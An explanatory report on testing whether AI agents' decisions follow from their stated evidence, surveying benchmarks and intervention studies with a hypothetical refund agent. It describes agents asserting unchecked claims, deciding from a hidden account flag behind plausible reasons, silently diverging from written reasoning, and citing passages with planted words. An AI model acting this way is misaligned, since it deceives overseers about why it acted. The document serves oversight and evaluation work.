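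|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English TSR | 87.14% | 80.00% | 70.00% | 57.14% | 57.14% | 54.29% |
| English ESR | 70.00% | 57.14% | 61.43% | 51.43% | 50.00% | 35.71% |
| English GSR | 55.71% | 35.71% | 51.43% | 45.71% | 35.71% | 22.86% |
| Korean TSR | 81.33% | 74.00% | 56.67% | 16.00% | 8.00% | 24.00% |
| Korean ESR | 70.67% | 42.00% | 44.00% | 10.00% | 0.67% | 13.33% |
| Korean GSR | 45.33% | 30.00% | 27.33% | 4.67% | 0.00% | 10.00% |

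Gemini appeared to complete 61 of the 70 English tasks. In 12 of those it had not seen all the required evidence, and in another 10 it had seen the evidence but made claims that went beyond it. That left grounded answers on 39 tasks, or 55.71% of the 70. Claude completed far more English tasks than MolmoWeb-8B, a small open model, but gave fewer grounded answers. The commercial models date from May 2026 or earlier, so the gaps between completion and grounded-answer rates are more informative now than the models' rankings.

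In one task, a user with a finance background and no technical experience wanted a beginner-friendly data analytics certificate on Coursera. The agent waited on the home page without opening anything, then recommended a Google certificate, describing its curriculum and saying it suited beginners. The home page showed the certificate's name and provider but not its difficulty. The recommendation may well be good, but the agent had not checked whether the certificate suited beginners, which mattered most to the user.

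Instructions to rely on the website did not solve the problem. When Nam and colleagues told Gemini not to use its internal knowledge and gave it examples of evidence-based browsing, the grounded share of its successful English answers rose from 64% to 74%. But it completed fewer tasks, and the number of grounded answers fell from 39 to 32. Grounded answers also did not require longer browsing. On Korean tasks, Gemini's grounded successes took about 16 steps on average, compared with 19 for all its successes.

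### How the EVIDENT judge works, and what it loses

An LLM judge produced these labels. It first wrote down the visible text and visual details in the screenshots, then matched the checklist and the answer's claims to those notes, and finally decided what the notes supported. On 126 runs that people also labeled, the main judge chose the same outcome as the people, out of four options, in 115 (91.27%). Agreement was lowest on visual tasks, at about 86%. Three annotators also reviewed 27 Gemini runs that the judge had labeled as successful but missing required evidence, and all three agreed with the label in 25. Because the review covered only runs the judge had given this label, it doesn't measure how many such runs the judge missed.

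The same judge agreed with people much less often when it worked from the screenshots directly:

| Judge's input | Runs of 1–17 steps | 18–34 steps | 35–50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes extracted from screenshots | 89% | 97% | 89% |
| All screenshots at reduced resolution | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| Eight screenshots at a time, plus earlier extracted text | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Eight screenshots at a time | 63% | 58% | 58% |

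Nam and colleagues attribute this to the limit on how many images a judge can handle at once. To fit a long run, the judge must shrink the screenshots, which blurs small details, or view a few at a time, which separates related facts that appear many pages apart. Extraction lets the judge examine the screenshots closely first and then reason over short notes on the whole run.

But the notes are also a summary of the raw inputs, so they can lose evidence just as an agent's summary can. In one run, an agent recommended a table partly for its round top and slim legs, which were visible in the product photo. The extraction step left those details out, and all three judge models tested failed to recognize the answer as grounded. Using a different judge for the later steps would not have helped, because the input to those steps did not include the photo.

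A team using this design should keep the original screenshots or documents and check them whenever the judge finds a claim unsupported. It should also decide which inferences to allow. EVIDENT's judge accepts only what the notes explicitly show. Read literally, that rule would exclude "34 days" because the records contain only the two dates.

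## Checking that the decision follows from the stated evidence

An agent can extract the right facts and still make a decision that doesn't follow from them, as when the refund agent writes "34 days" and approves the refund. Cosine similarity barely detects this kind of error. The strongest consistency check for the second link is possible when a rule maps the evidence to a decision. A team can then apply the rule to the agent's own evidence and compare the result with the agent's decision. Decisions without a fixed rule need weaker checks, which depend more on someone's judgment of the reasons.

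### Re-deriving the decision

The check takes four steps:

1. Write the rule as a function that takes facts and returns a decision.
2. Read those facts from the agent's evidence, leaving the raw inputs aside.
3. Run the function.
4. Compare its result with the agent's decision.

With f for the rule, e for the evidence and d for the decision in each of n cases:

agreement = (1/n) Σ 1[ f(eᵢ) = dᵢ ]

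The shop's function approves a refund within 60 days of delivery if the item arrived damaged, and within 30 days otherwise. It also needs a third result, "undetermined", for evidence that omits a fact that could change the decision. Evidence of "24 days" leads to approval and "70 days" to refusal, whether or not the item arrived damaged. "34 days" alone is undetermined, because the decision depends on whether the item arrived damaged.

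Running the same function on the raw inputs shows where an error arose. In these cases the item was undamaged and the evidence records that:

| Days in the evidence | Rule on raw inputs | Rule on evidence | Agent's decision | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | None found |
| 24 | Refuse | Approve | Approve | In the evidence |
| 34 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | In the decision |
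| 24 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | In both |

In the last case the two errors cancel and the customer gets the right answer, so a team that looks only at outcomes would miss both errors. The hidden flag from the earlier example would also pass this check, because agreement with the rule does not show that the evidence caused the decision.

Code should apply the rule, because a language model can know a rule and still fail to follow it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this the "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm for a problem but departs from it when solving the problem itself. Running the algorithm in an external interpreter avoids this problem. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) adds that changing the tone or the order of the rules can alter a model's verdict. It separates matching a case to the policy from reasoning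 over the policy, and uses formal logic for the reasoning.

Compiled rules can still be wrong or incomplete. *Trace2Policy* (2026) distilled rules from experts' decisions and compiled them into Python. Those rules scored between 77% and 80% on three production benchmarks, with no calls to a language model. A mismatch between a rule's result and an agent's decision is therefore a reason to examine both the rule and the agent.

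### An airline policy as questions and code

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a similar check on agents that change bookings for a simulated airline. A language model first converts the written policy into three parts:

- Yes/no questions, such as whether the customer asked to cancel this reservation.
- A Boolean rule that combines the answers. The policy allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline canceled the flight, the ticket is business class, or insurance covers the reason.
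- A Python function for dates, amounts and counts.

When the agent proposes a change, the code examines the tool records, and a decision model answers the questions from the conversation. An answer counts as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If the change breaks the policy, the software returns it to the agent with an explanation.

| Check on GPT-4.1's proposed changes | Tasks completed |
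|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Return every change once, without examining it | 50% |
| Decision model only | 57% |
| Code only | 68% |
| Code and decision model | 72% |

Most of the gain here comes from code, but the figures are from a single run of 50 tasks, so the difference between 68% and 72% is only two tasks. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, returning every change once helped as much as the full check, which suggests that a second attempt can help by itself.

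The check also missed many errors. Of 101 incorrect changes in a labeled sample, 42 passed all the compiled questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not the customer's request. A refund rule would likewise pass a refund for the wrong one of two eligible orders. Because this check compares the proposed change with the tool records rather than with the agent's summary, you can't tell from a failure whether the agent misread the records or misapplied the policy.

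### The poker study

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, used poker to separate these errors. Four copies of a language model played Texas Hold'em against each other, and a simulation estimated each hand's chance of winning, known as its equity. A player compares equity with the pot odds, which are the share of the resulting pot that the player must pay to stay in:

pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

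If the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. Calling makes money on average if equity is higher than that.

Wang instructed the model to write four labeled lines before acting. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote:

| Line | Content |
|---|---|
| Equity | 0.42 |
| Pot odds | 0.167 |
| Rule | Fold if equity is below the pot odds; raise if it is more than 0.05 above them; otherwise call |
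| Decision | Call |

The threshold for raising is 0.217, so the rule requires a raise. The model called because it rated the hand as marginal against several opponents, a factor the rule doesn't include. The decision therefore doesn't follow from the rule the model had just written down. An expert might also have called, since the rule is a simplification that Wang supplied in the prompt.

Haiku produced 1,928 complete records, and its decision matched the simulation's recommended play in 62.1% of them. Wang sorted the errors that had all four lines by cause, then repeated the exercise with DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before answering:

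| Cause of the error | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Rule misapplied | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline case | 28.8% | 40.1% |
| Number of errors sorted | 653 | 466 |

Better estimates would help DeepSeek most, while Haiku also needs to follow the rule. More generally, training a model to reason may narrow the gap between what it recognizes and what it does. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tests whether models call a tool when they need one. One Qwen3 model recognized the need but didn't call the tool more often than it called the tool without recognizing a need, by about 43 percentage points. In the reasoning version of the same model, the difference was 2 points.

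Haiku was too cautious in 99.5% of its 218 misapplications, calling, checking or folding when the rule required a raise. Wang argues that a model unable to compare two numbers would err about equally in both directions. But raising is the boldest action, so if the rule usually required it, most misapplications would be too cautious whatever their cause. The size of the errors is better evidence of hedging. The model's stated equity exceeded the threshold for raising by 0.19 on average, so an arithmetic slip is unlikely.

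A second experiment supports the same explanation. Wang told two of the four players to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the quality of the hand. Those two misapplied the rule in 6.8% of decisions, compared with 13.9% for the other two, and matched the recommended play more often (68.8% compared with 60.6%). Including the rule in the prompt without asking for the labeled lines did not reliably help. Haiku matched the recommended play 54.6% of the time with the rule and 61.0% when told to think step by step without it.

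These counts probably understate how often the models broke the rule. Wang looked for misapplications only among decisions that differed from the recommended play, so the counts miss any decision that broke the rule but happened to match that play. A team re-deriving decisions should include the cases that turned out well.

### How a parser created a false gap

Wang also checked whether the models carried out the decisions they stated. The result depended on how the software read the stated decision. One method searched the model's free text for phrases such as "should raise" and used the last match. The other read an explicit tag on its own line.

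| Model | Contradictions found in free text | Contradictions found with a tag |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Too little text to read | 1.4% |

Models often mention actions in their reasoning that they reject. If the refund agent wrote "I refuse this request, though I should approve it if the item was damaged", this kind of parser would record an approval. Someone relying on the free-text figure would conclude that Haiku ignored its own decisions a quarter of the time, and might try to fix a step that worked in more than 99% of cases.

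### What the agent should record

The refund agent should therefore write its decision record in separate fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Facts the rule uses | Days since delivery: 34; damaged: no |
| Rule and version | Refund window, version 3 |
| Decision, from a fixed list | Refuse |
| Reason for any exception | None |

The list of facts must allow "unknown" as a value, or the agent may guess. If staff can depart from the rule, the field for exceptions separates deliberate exceptions from mistakes. Naming the policy version prevents false alarms after the shop changes its policy.

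A team should count missing records separately. DeepSeek-Reasoner supplied the tag in only 62% of responses, and the decisions without one may have been worse than the rest. Asking for a record can also change how the agent decides, so the team should keep the same format in testing and in live use. If the rule covers every case, the shop could use code to make the decision and use the agent only to find the facts.

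### Decisions with no fixed rule

Suppose the shop's staff may grant a late refund when circumstances beyond the customer's control caused the delay. A customer asks on day 34 and explains that she was in the hospital from day 10 to day 32. No formula gives the answer, but a checker can still test whether the evidence supports the decision. The evidence supports "an exception is permitted" much better than "the shop must pay a full refund", so the checker should state the weaker claim if that is all the policy requires.

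Another approach lists the inferences that a good justification needs and checks for each one. Srinivasan (2026), in *Four-Axis Decision Alignment for Long-Horizon Enterprise AI Agents*, did this for loan applications and insurance claims, using a language model to judge entailment. With m required inferences r:

coherence = (1/m) Σ 1[ the justification entails rⱼ ]

For the hospital case, the required inferences might be that illness prevented the return, that the shop can resell the item and that the policy permits an exception. A justification that includes two of the three scores 0.67. In Srinivasan's pilot, agents that kept a running summary of each case made the right decision 83% of the time, but their justifications contained only 62% of the required inferences on average. The pilot used only ten cases at each of three memory sizes, and the same model served as agent and judge. The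 score can also penalize a sound justification that relies on inferences missing from the list.

A rubric of faults is more flexible because it doesn't require a model answer. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, use six types of fault to find and repair weak steps before an agent acts. An LLM judge could apply the same list to the late refund:

| Fault | Possible example |
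|---|---|
| Missing assumption | The agent takes for granted that nobody else could have posted the parcel |
| Invalid precondition | It applies an exception that requires proof of illness, without any proof |
| Unjustified inference | It concludes from 12 earlier orders that the item is unused |
| Circular reasoning | It calls the case exceptional because it deserves an exception |
| Contradiction | It describes the item as unused, then deducts money for wear |
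| Overgeneralization | It concludes that any illness justifies any delay |

The judge should name the faulty step and the type of error, since a developer can't tell what to fix from "poorly reasoned". It should also separate errors of fact from errors of reasoning. *RuleTrek* (2026), a benchmark of rule-based reasoning, instructs its judge to score the two separately and to assess each step on its stated premises, so that one early mistake isn't counted twice. A separate check covers the final answer.

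### Several acceptable decisions

A full refund, store credit and an exchange might all be reasonable for the customer who was in the hospital. The team can list the acceptable actions before seeing the agent's choice, and count the decision as aligned if it is on the list. Comparing the choice with a single correct answer would count two of the three reasonable actions as wrong.

If decisions have measurable costs, the team can compare those. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had models manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Each week the model read reports, wrote down what it believed was happening and placed an order. The score places the model's total cost between those of two reference policies:

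skill = (C_simple − C_agent) / (C_simple − C_reference)

The simple policy tops up stock to a fixed level and ignores all warning signs. The reference policy receives the same reports as the model and estimates the hidden state of ports, suppliers and demand. In one run, costs were $9,101 for the simple policy, $8,539 for Claude Sonnet 5 and $6,932 for the reference. Compared with the simple policy, Claude Sonnet 5 saved $562 and the reference saved $2,169, which gives the model a skill of 562/2,169, or 0.26.

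Four models noticed between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their average skill ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so DeepSeek did worse than a policy that ignored the problems. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified congestion at the port, but then ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit. It didn't take into account that many of those units were stuck behind the same congestion.

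The reference policy also knew the true probabilities of each problem, while the models had only a verbal description, so poor decisions don't account for all of the shortfall. The design is still fairer than judging an agent with hindsight. If the customer produces a hospital letter a week after a refusal, the letter may change the right outcome, but it doesn't show that the refusal was unreasonable at the time.

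### When the evidence is insufficient

Sometimes no final decision follows from the evidence, and the agent should ask for more information or pass the case to a person. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, built a benchmark, SeekBench, that scores search agents by how much evidence they hold. At each turn, the evidence gets one point if it is clear and one if it is sufficient:

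E = clarity + sufficiency

An ideal agent answers only when E is 2. The benchmark measures the distance from this ideal, where k is the evidence score and the target is 1 for k = 2 and 0 otherwise:

calibration error = Σ P(E = k) × | P(answer given E = k) − target(k) |

| Agent | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but gave no answer | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
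| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.1% | 3.0% | 0.329 |
| Same model, with examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% | 0.317 |
| Agents trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% | 0.309 |

Training greatly reduced premature answers but hardly changed the combined error, so a team should report the two failure rates separately. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered without any, so waiting for good evidence was worthwhile. These are small models from 2024 and 2025, and their accuracy is no guide to that of current agents.

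Training did not improve the reasoning itself. The untrained model with examples in its prompt had the highest share of reasoning steps supported by the retrieved evidence, at 0.27. One trained agent found a document naming the winner of a television show, ignored it, kept searching and eventually gave the right name.

A team also has to check that caution doesn't block good decisions. None of the six agent designs in Srinivasan's main comparison ever declined to decide. In a pilot, one of them decided all 10 cases correctly. When Srinivasan added a check for missing facts, it decided only 2, both correctly. With looser wording, it decided 7. The original design made no mistakes on these cases, so the pilot couldn't show whether abstaining prevents wrong decisions.

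### Grounded reasons and wrong decisions

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tested whether agents acting for a client can resist manipulated information. In this part of the benchmark, the agent chooses from a list of options and cites evidence for each reason. The correct option is the one that the genuine evidence supports. The researchers sorted 100 replies from one trained model, Marin-8B-Instruct, by hand:

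| | Reasons traceable to genuine evidence | Reasons weakly grounded or ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decision | 70% | 8% |
| Wrong decision | 19% | 3% |

Well-grounded reasons were a poor guide to whether the decision was right. Decisions with well-grounded reasons were correct in 70 of 89 cases (79%), and the others in 8 of 11 (73%), though eleven cases are too few for a firm comparison. Approving every reply with well-grounded reasons would have let through 19 wrong decisions, and checking only the outcome would have passed 8 replies whose reasons were not well grounded.

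In one of the wrong decisions, the agent had to say whether the evidence supported or refuted a claim that outsiders had influenced a policy. The evidence included an expert finding of no outside influence. The agent chose "supported" and accurately cited a sentence stating that only authorized evidence had informed the policy, but that sentence gave no reason to believe the claim.

Huang and colleagues compute their faithfulness score by checking each reason separately against its source. The score does not measure whether the reasons together justify the decision, so replies like this one can get full marks. An agent can also raise its score by giving fewer reasons. After training, the models they tested gave between 2.3 and 2.9 reasons per reply on average, down from about 3.5, although the remaining reasons were also better grounded.

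The model chose correctly in 87.2% of shopping tasks, where it could often match a product against stated requirements, but in 69.0% of tasks that required weighing evidence. Code could re-derive many of the shopping decisions, so human reviewers would be more useful on the decisions that require weighing evidence.

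## Testing whether the evidence changes the decision

A refund agent that refuses because of a hidden account flag can write the same text as one that refuses because 34 days have passed, so it passes every check described so far. The two agents would act differently if the evidence changed, for example to "24 days". To find out whether a decision depends on the evidence, a team has to change the evidence and run the agent again.

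### How to run the test

This kind of deliberate edit is called an intervention. The test takes six steps:

1. Save everything the agent had when it finished writing its evidence, including the prompt, the raw inputs and the tool results.
2. Change one item of evidence so that the rule requires a different decision, and leave everything else alone. For example, "34 days" becomes "24 days".
3. Delete whatever the agent wrote after that point, and let it continue from the edited text several times.
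4. Repeat step 3 with the original evidence.
5. Repeat it with a harmless edit, which resembles the real one but leaves the correct decision unchanged, such as "35 days".
6. Compare how often the agent reaches the new decision:

effect = share of new decisions after the decisive edit − share after the harmless edit

The software should replay recorded tool results and block payments, or the test will send out real refunds.

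Here are invented results for the two agents, with 20 runs of each version:

| Version | Approvals, agent that uses the evidence | Approvals, agent that follows the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "34 days", flag present | 1 | 0 |
| Harmless edit: "35 days", flag present | 2 | 1 |
| Decisive edit: "24 days", flag present | 16 | 1 |
| Original evidence, flag removed from the inputs | 1 | 17 |

The effect of the evidence is 16/20 − 2/20 = 0.70 for the first agent and 0 for the second. The unedited reruns show how often the decision changes by chance. The harmless edit also shows how the agent reacts to altered text, and "35 days" contradicts the dates in the records just as "24 days" does. The first three rows show that the second agent ignores its evidence, but not what it uses instead. The test in the last row finds the cause by changing the inputs, but this only works if someone suspects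 the flag.

A similar test for search agents removes whole documents. At each search step, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents the agent saw and replays the run from there, leaving the earlier steps unchanged. It repeats this for every document. The paper attributes any later difference to the missing document alone, but this is safe only if replaying the run with nothing deleted always gives the same result.

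### Editing checklists, queries and code traces

In March 2026, Somov and colleagues published a test of this kind covering 12 models and four tasks. In each task, the model first writes a structure, such as a checklist, and a fixed rule turns that structure into a decision, so every edit to the structure has one correct result. In one example, a model marked seven items of a chemistry checklist as true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one item to false, and the model gave a 6.

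The researchers introduced an error into the original structure if it was correct and replaced it with the correct one if it was wrong. They then put the edited structure at the start of the model's reply and let the model add only the decision.

With f for the rule, e for the structure, d for the decision and an asterisk for the versions after the edit, they calculated two scores over N cases:

consistency before = (1/N) Σ 1[ f(eᵢ) = dᵢ ]

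consistency before and after = (1/N) Σ 1[ f(eᵢ) = dᵢ and f(eᵢ*) = dᵢ* ]

The first is the agreement rate used for re-deriving decisions. The second also requires the new decision to follow from the edited structure. These are the averages of the 12 models' results:

| Task | Structure | Edit that introduces an error | Before | After alone | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | True/false checklist | Flip items | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
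| Fact-checking | Answers to yes/no questions | Flip answers | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Checking statements against tables | Database-style query | Change a column or operator | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Tracing code | Values of variables at each step | Change a value | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

For fact-checking, Somov and colleagues report means of about 0.72 before the edit and 0.49 both before and after it. These match the averages when the largest model, Qwen3-235B, is excluded.

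Part of the fall from 0.72 to 0.49 comes from how the scores are defined, not from models ignoring edits. The second score adds a condition, so it can never be higher than the first. A model that always used the structure but applied the rule correctly only 70% of the time, with independent errors, would score 0.70 and then 0.49. The "after alone" column avoids this problem. It shows a clear drop for fact-checking and code, a small one for grading, and a rise for tables, where many decisions didn't follow from the model's own query even before the edit.

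On code tracing, Qwen3-235B was consistent in 74% of cases before the edit, 17% after it, and 16% both times. Errors in applying the rule can't easily explain a drop this large. For example, suppose a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace shows 4 after the first step, and the answer is 8. If someone changes the 4 to a 7, the answer that follows from the trace is 14, but a model that reads the function can ignore the trace and still answer 8.

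The larger Qwen models were generally worse at following edited traces, probably because they could better work out the answer from the code. But on chemistry grading, where adding up the checklist is the only simple way to get the score, the larger models usually followed edits better. A stronger model may therefore rely less on its written evidence when the inputs give it another way to reach the answer.

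Models also followed edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. If staff correct a wrong "24 days" to "34 days" in the refund agent's evidence, the agent might still approve the refund, so the shop should check that the decision changed too.

All 12 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and had between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. The researchers switched off the Qwen 3 models' reasoning mode, which generates long reasoning text before the answer. The results may therefore not apply to current commercial agents, which usually reason before they decide.

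### Why a tool closed most of the gap

Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models pass the structure to a tool that applied the rule and returned the decision. The gap between the two consistency scores fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and task.

The tool adds up the checklist or executes the trace, so the model can't make mistakes in that step. The model also can't substitute an answer it worked out from the inputs, because the tool's result is the decision. The experiment doesn't show which of these two effects mattered more. Somov and colleagues call the gap "largely computational" in their conclusion, but for the code task they attribute it to models bypassing the trace.

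A small gap can also be misleading. The smallest Llama model had a gap of zero on the table task without a tool because its decisions never followed from its queries, before or after the edit. Using the tool also lowered average accuracy on three of the four tasks, including a drop from 0.49 to 0.28 on tables. One likely reason is that the tool applies the rule even to a faulty structure, while a model without the tool can sometimes get the right answer despite the faults.

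This is another reason for the shop to let code apply the refund rule. The account flag could then influence the decision only by changing the facts the agent reports, for example if the agent more often described flagged customers' items as worn. Comparing the evidence with the raw inputs can catch that.

### When the agent is right to reject the edit

An agent that reads "24 days" next to a delivery date of 9 March and a request dated 12 April has good reason to distrust the number, because the dates are 34 days apart. If it recalculates and refuses the refund, it has acted correctly, but a simple intervention test would count this as a failure because changing the number didn't change the decision.

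This problem affects the most striking figures in the field. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reversed the logic of the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o and let it continue. A second model compared the new answer with the original. If the two were nearly the same despite a strong edit, Khanzadeh counted a violation:

| Questions | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 92% |
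| Science | 96% |
| Mathematics and logic | 20% |

In one case, the edit made the agent start from the claim that humans do not cause global warming, but its answer barely changed. Khanzadeh observes that agents often noticed the contradiction in later steps and returned to what they knew, and calls this good for accuracy but "catastrophic" for faithfulness. That judgment is too harsh when the agent openly corrects the false step, because its answer may then depend on the correction. The percentages are also uncertain, because the setup describes 500 questions but the results describe an audit of 30 reasoning traces, too few to produce these three figures.

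RFEval handles corrections better. Han and colleagues inserted flawed reasoning at the start of a model's reasoning in 7,186 problems across seven tasks. A model that identified the flaw and explained why it disagreed could still count as consistent. The test penalized silent corrections, where the reasoning supports one answer and the model gives another without explanation. It used only cases where the inserted reasoning contradicted the model's original position, because otherwise an unchanged answer wouldn't show whether the inserted reasoning had any effect.

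Even with this allowance, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful. Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, and fewer came from the insertion having no influence. Average faithfulness was 24% for code and 28% for mathematics, compared with 70% for legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that models have to repair an error in code or mathematics to finish the problem, which creates more opportunities for silent corrections.

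In two model families, versions trained only on worked examples scored about 60%. Adding reinforcement learning, which mainly rewarded correct final answers and proper formatting, lowered the scores to 46% and 51%.

A team can tell the agent to prioritize the evidence over the inputs, but Somov and colleagues found this unreliable. With their strongest instructions, Qwen3-32B's score on fact-checking before and after the edit rose from 0.50 to 0.76, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 0.31 to 0.21. The instruction would also be unwise in live use because it tells the agent to trust its notes even when the records contradict them.

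There are better ways to handle the conflict:

- Withhold the raw inputs when the agent decides, if the live system also works that way. The agent then has nothing to contradict the edit.
- Change the inputs and the evidence together, for example by moving the delivery to 19 March. This shows whether the decision depends on the number of days, but not whether the agent took that number from its evidence or recalculated it from the dates.
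- Leave the conflict in place and count open rejections separately from silent ones.

For most teams, the last option is the most informative. An agent that writes "the evidence says 24 days, but the dates are 34 days apart" has found an error, while one that refuses without mentioning the contradiction needs further testing.

### Necessary factors, sufficient factors and redundant evidence

Changing one fact can also leave the decision the same because another fact justifies it. Suppose the customer's request is late and the item is worn, and either fact alone requires a refusal. Changing "34 days" to "24 days" leaves the refusal in place, and so does changing "worn" to "unused". Someone who edited each fact separately would conclude that neither mattered.

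Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, therefore measure two things for each factor f:

necessity(f) = share of reruns in which the output changes when only f changes

sufficiency(f) = share of reruns in which the output stays the same when f remains and the other factors are removed

In the example, lateness has low necessity but high sufficiency. Editing both facts at once would also show that the decision depends on them together.

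Pawar and colleagues gave models 18 facts about a client and asked them to recommend one of 13 financial advisors and name the three facts that most influenced the choice. In a second task, the models rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5 and named the three kinds of risk that most influenced the rating. Each task had 100 cases. Four of the eight models are GPT-5.4 at different reasoning settings, so there are five distinct models.

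| Average over the eight models | Advisor | Prompt risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Rank correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed factor beat the weakest named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The stated reasons were informative but incomplete. Models named jailbreak attempts (efforts to get around a model's safety rules) more often than any other risk, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the scores more, so a reviewer who counted the stated reasons would have concentrated on the wrong risk.

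The 57.6% probably overstates the problem, though. It compares the highest score among 15 unnamed facts with the lowest among three named ones, and each score comes from only three reruns. With that much noise, an unnamed fact would often score higher than a named one even if all 18 facts had equal influence. As a group, the three named facts were slightly more necessary than the three highest-scoring unnamed ones (0.584 vs. 0.561).

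More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which facts to name. In the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a more sufficient fact fell from 76% with reasoning off to 40% at the highest setting. The order of the named facts didn't improve as steadily.

Li and colleagues compared the factors that models claim to use with the results of leaving out features, this time over whole data sets. They tested nine models in 15 decision settings and found frequent mismatches, including in accurate models.

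Redundancy also complicates tests on images. In *Learning to Seek Evidence*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that estimates the probability of a finding on a chest X-ray, with help from a tool that can point to a region of the image. When they masked the region the tool had chosen and ran the tool alone, its score didn't change, because it picked the next-best region. In 77 cases, they then masked the region the agent had used. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the true outcome (0 or 1), worsened from 0.441 to 0.470 (lower is better).

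Huang and colleagues go too far in taking the difference of 0.029 as confirmation that the evidence caused the decision, because they didn't mask random regions for comparison when testing the agent. They made that comparison only when testing the tool on its own, where masking regions marked by human annotators lowered the score by 0.133 and masking random regions lowered it by 0.084. Nearly two-thirds of the 0.133 drop might therefore have come from covering any part of the image. The agent also predicted poorly in these cases, since answering 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25.

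### Citations added after the answer

A citation is a claim about where an answer came from, so it needs an intervention test too. A model may cite a document that happens to agree with an answer the model could already produce. As Wallat and colleagues point out, it may also cite one that merely contains the same words.

To test for this second failure, Khan and Bhuyan asked a model which actor played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. The researchers then copied four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a passage about a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, even though the passage about Ledger was still available.

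To find how many citations moved because of the plant, they subtracted a control:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage, with the words) − P(cites the passage, without them)

The rate for the base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and 2.9% on a set of web texts. Three search agents trained from that model with rewards for correct answers did no better. The study could probably have detected a difference of about seven percentage points, so a smaller improvement is still possible.

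The control mattered most in another version of the test, where the researchers planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage in 79% to 90% of reruns with the planted words, but the rate was 100% without them. The first rate was high because the researchers had selected passages that the answer already cited, so it does not show that misattribution was common.

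Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite the planted one, since it contains the claim's words. The test shows that citations can follow a passage's wording, but not whether the answer depended on the passage the model first cited.

To test whether the cited evidence changes an agent's decision, a team has to remove or change the source. Suppose a refund agent refuses a request made after 34 days and cites the 30-day limit in the shop's policy. The team can change the limit in the policy to 40 days and rerun the case from the start. An agent that used the policy should now approve the request. If it still refuses and cites the policy for a 30-day limit, it probably took the limit from somewhere else.

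### Which studies had a suitable control

| Study | Edit | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Somov and colleagues | Structure changed before the decision | Original run only |
| Khanzadeh | First reasoning step reversed | Original run only |
| Han and colleagues | Flawed reasoning inserted | Original run only |
| Huang and colleagues | Image region masked | Unmasked image; random masks for the tool alone |
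| Pawar and colleagues | One factor changed or kept | Also replaced values with similar ones |
| Khan and Bhuyan | Words planted in a passage | Same passage without the words |

Pawar and colleagues ran the test closest to the harmless edit in the procedure above. In the prompt-risk task, they replaced a risky passage with another of the same kind, which shouldn't have changed the rating much. For the factor the model had ranked first, the rating still changed in 31% of reruns, compared with 71% when the new passage was of a different kind. Without this comparison, the top-ranked factor would seem to account for all 71 percentage points, but only about 40 came from changing the kind of risk.

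Khan and Bhuyan's main test did not compare the planted words with a harmless edit, such as four irrelevant words added to the end of the passage. The planted words always came last, so part of the effect could come from models tending to cite passages whose final words stand out. In a variant of the test, they replaced a passage with one from an unrelated question, both with and without the planted words. Without the words, models cited the unrelated passage in only 0.2% of 7,625 cases, so the replacement by itself had almost no effect.

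Setting a model's temperature to 0 makes it choose the most likely next word each time, which reduces random variation but may not remove it. Pawar and colleagues used temperature 0, yet about 24% of the positions in the top-three lists changed when they asked the same question again. A team should therefore run the unedited version several times, even at temperature 0.

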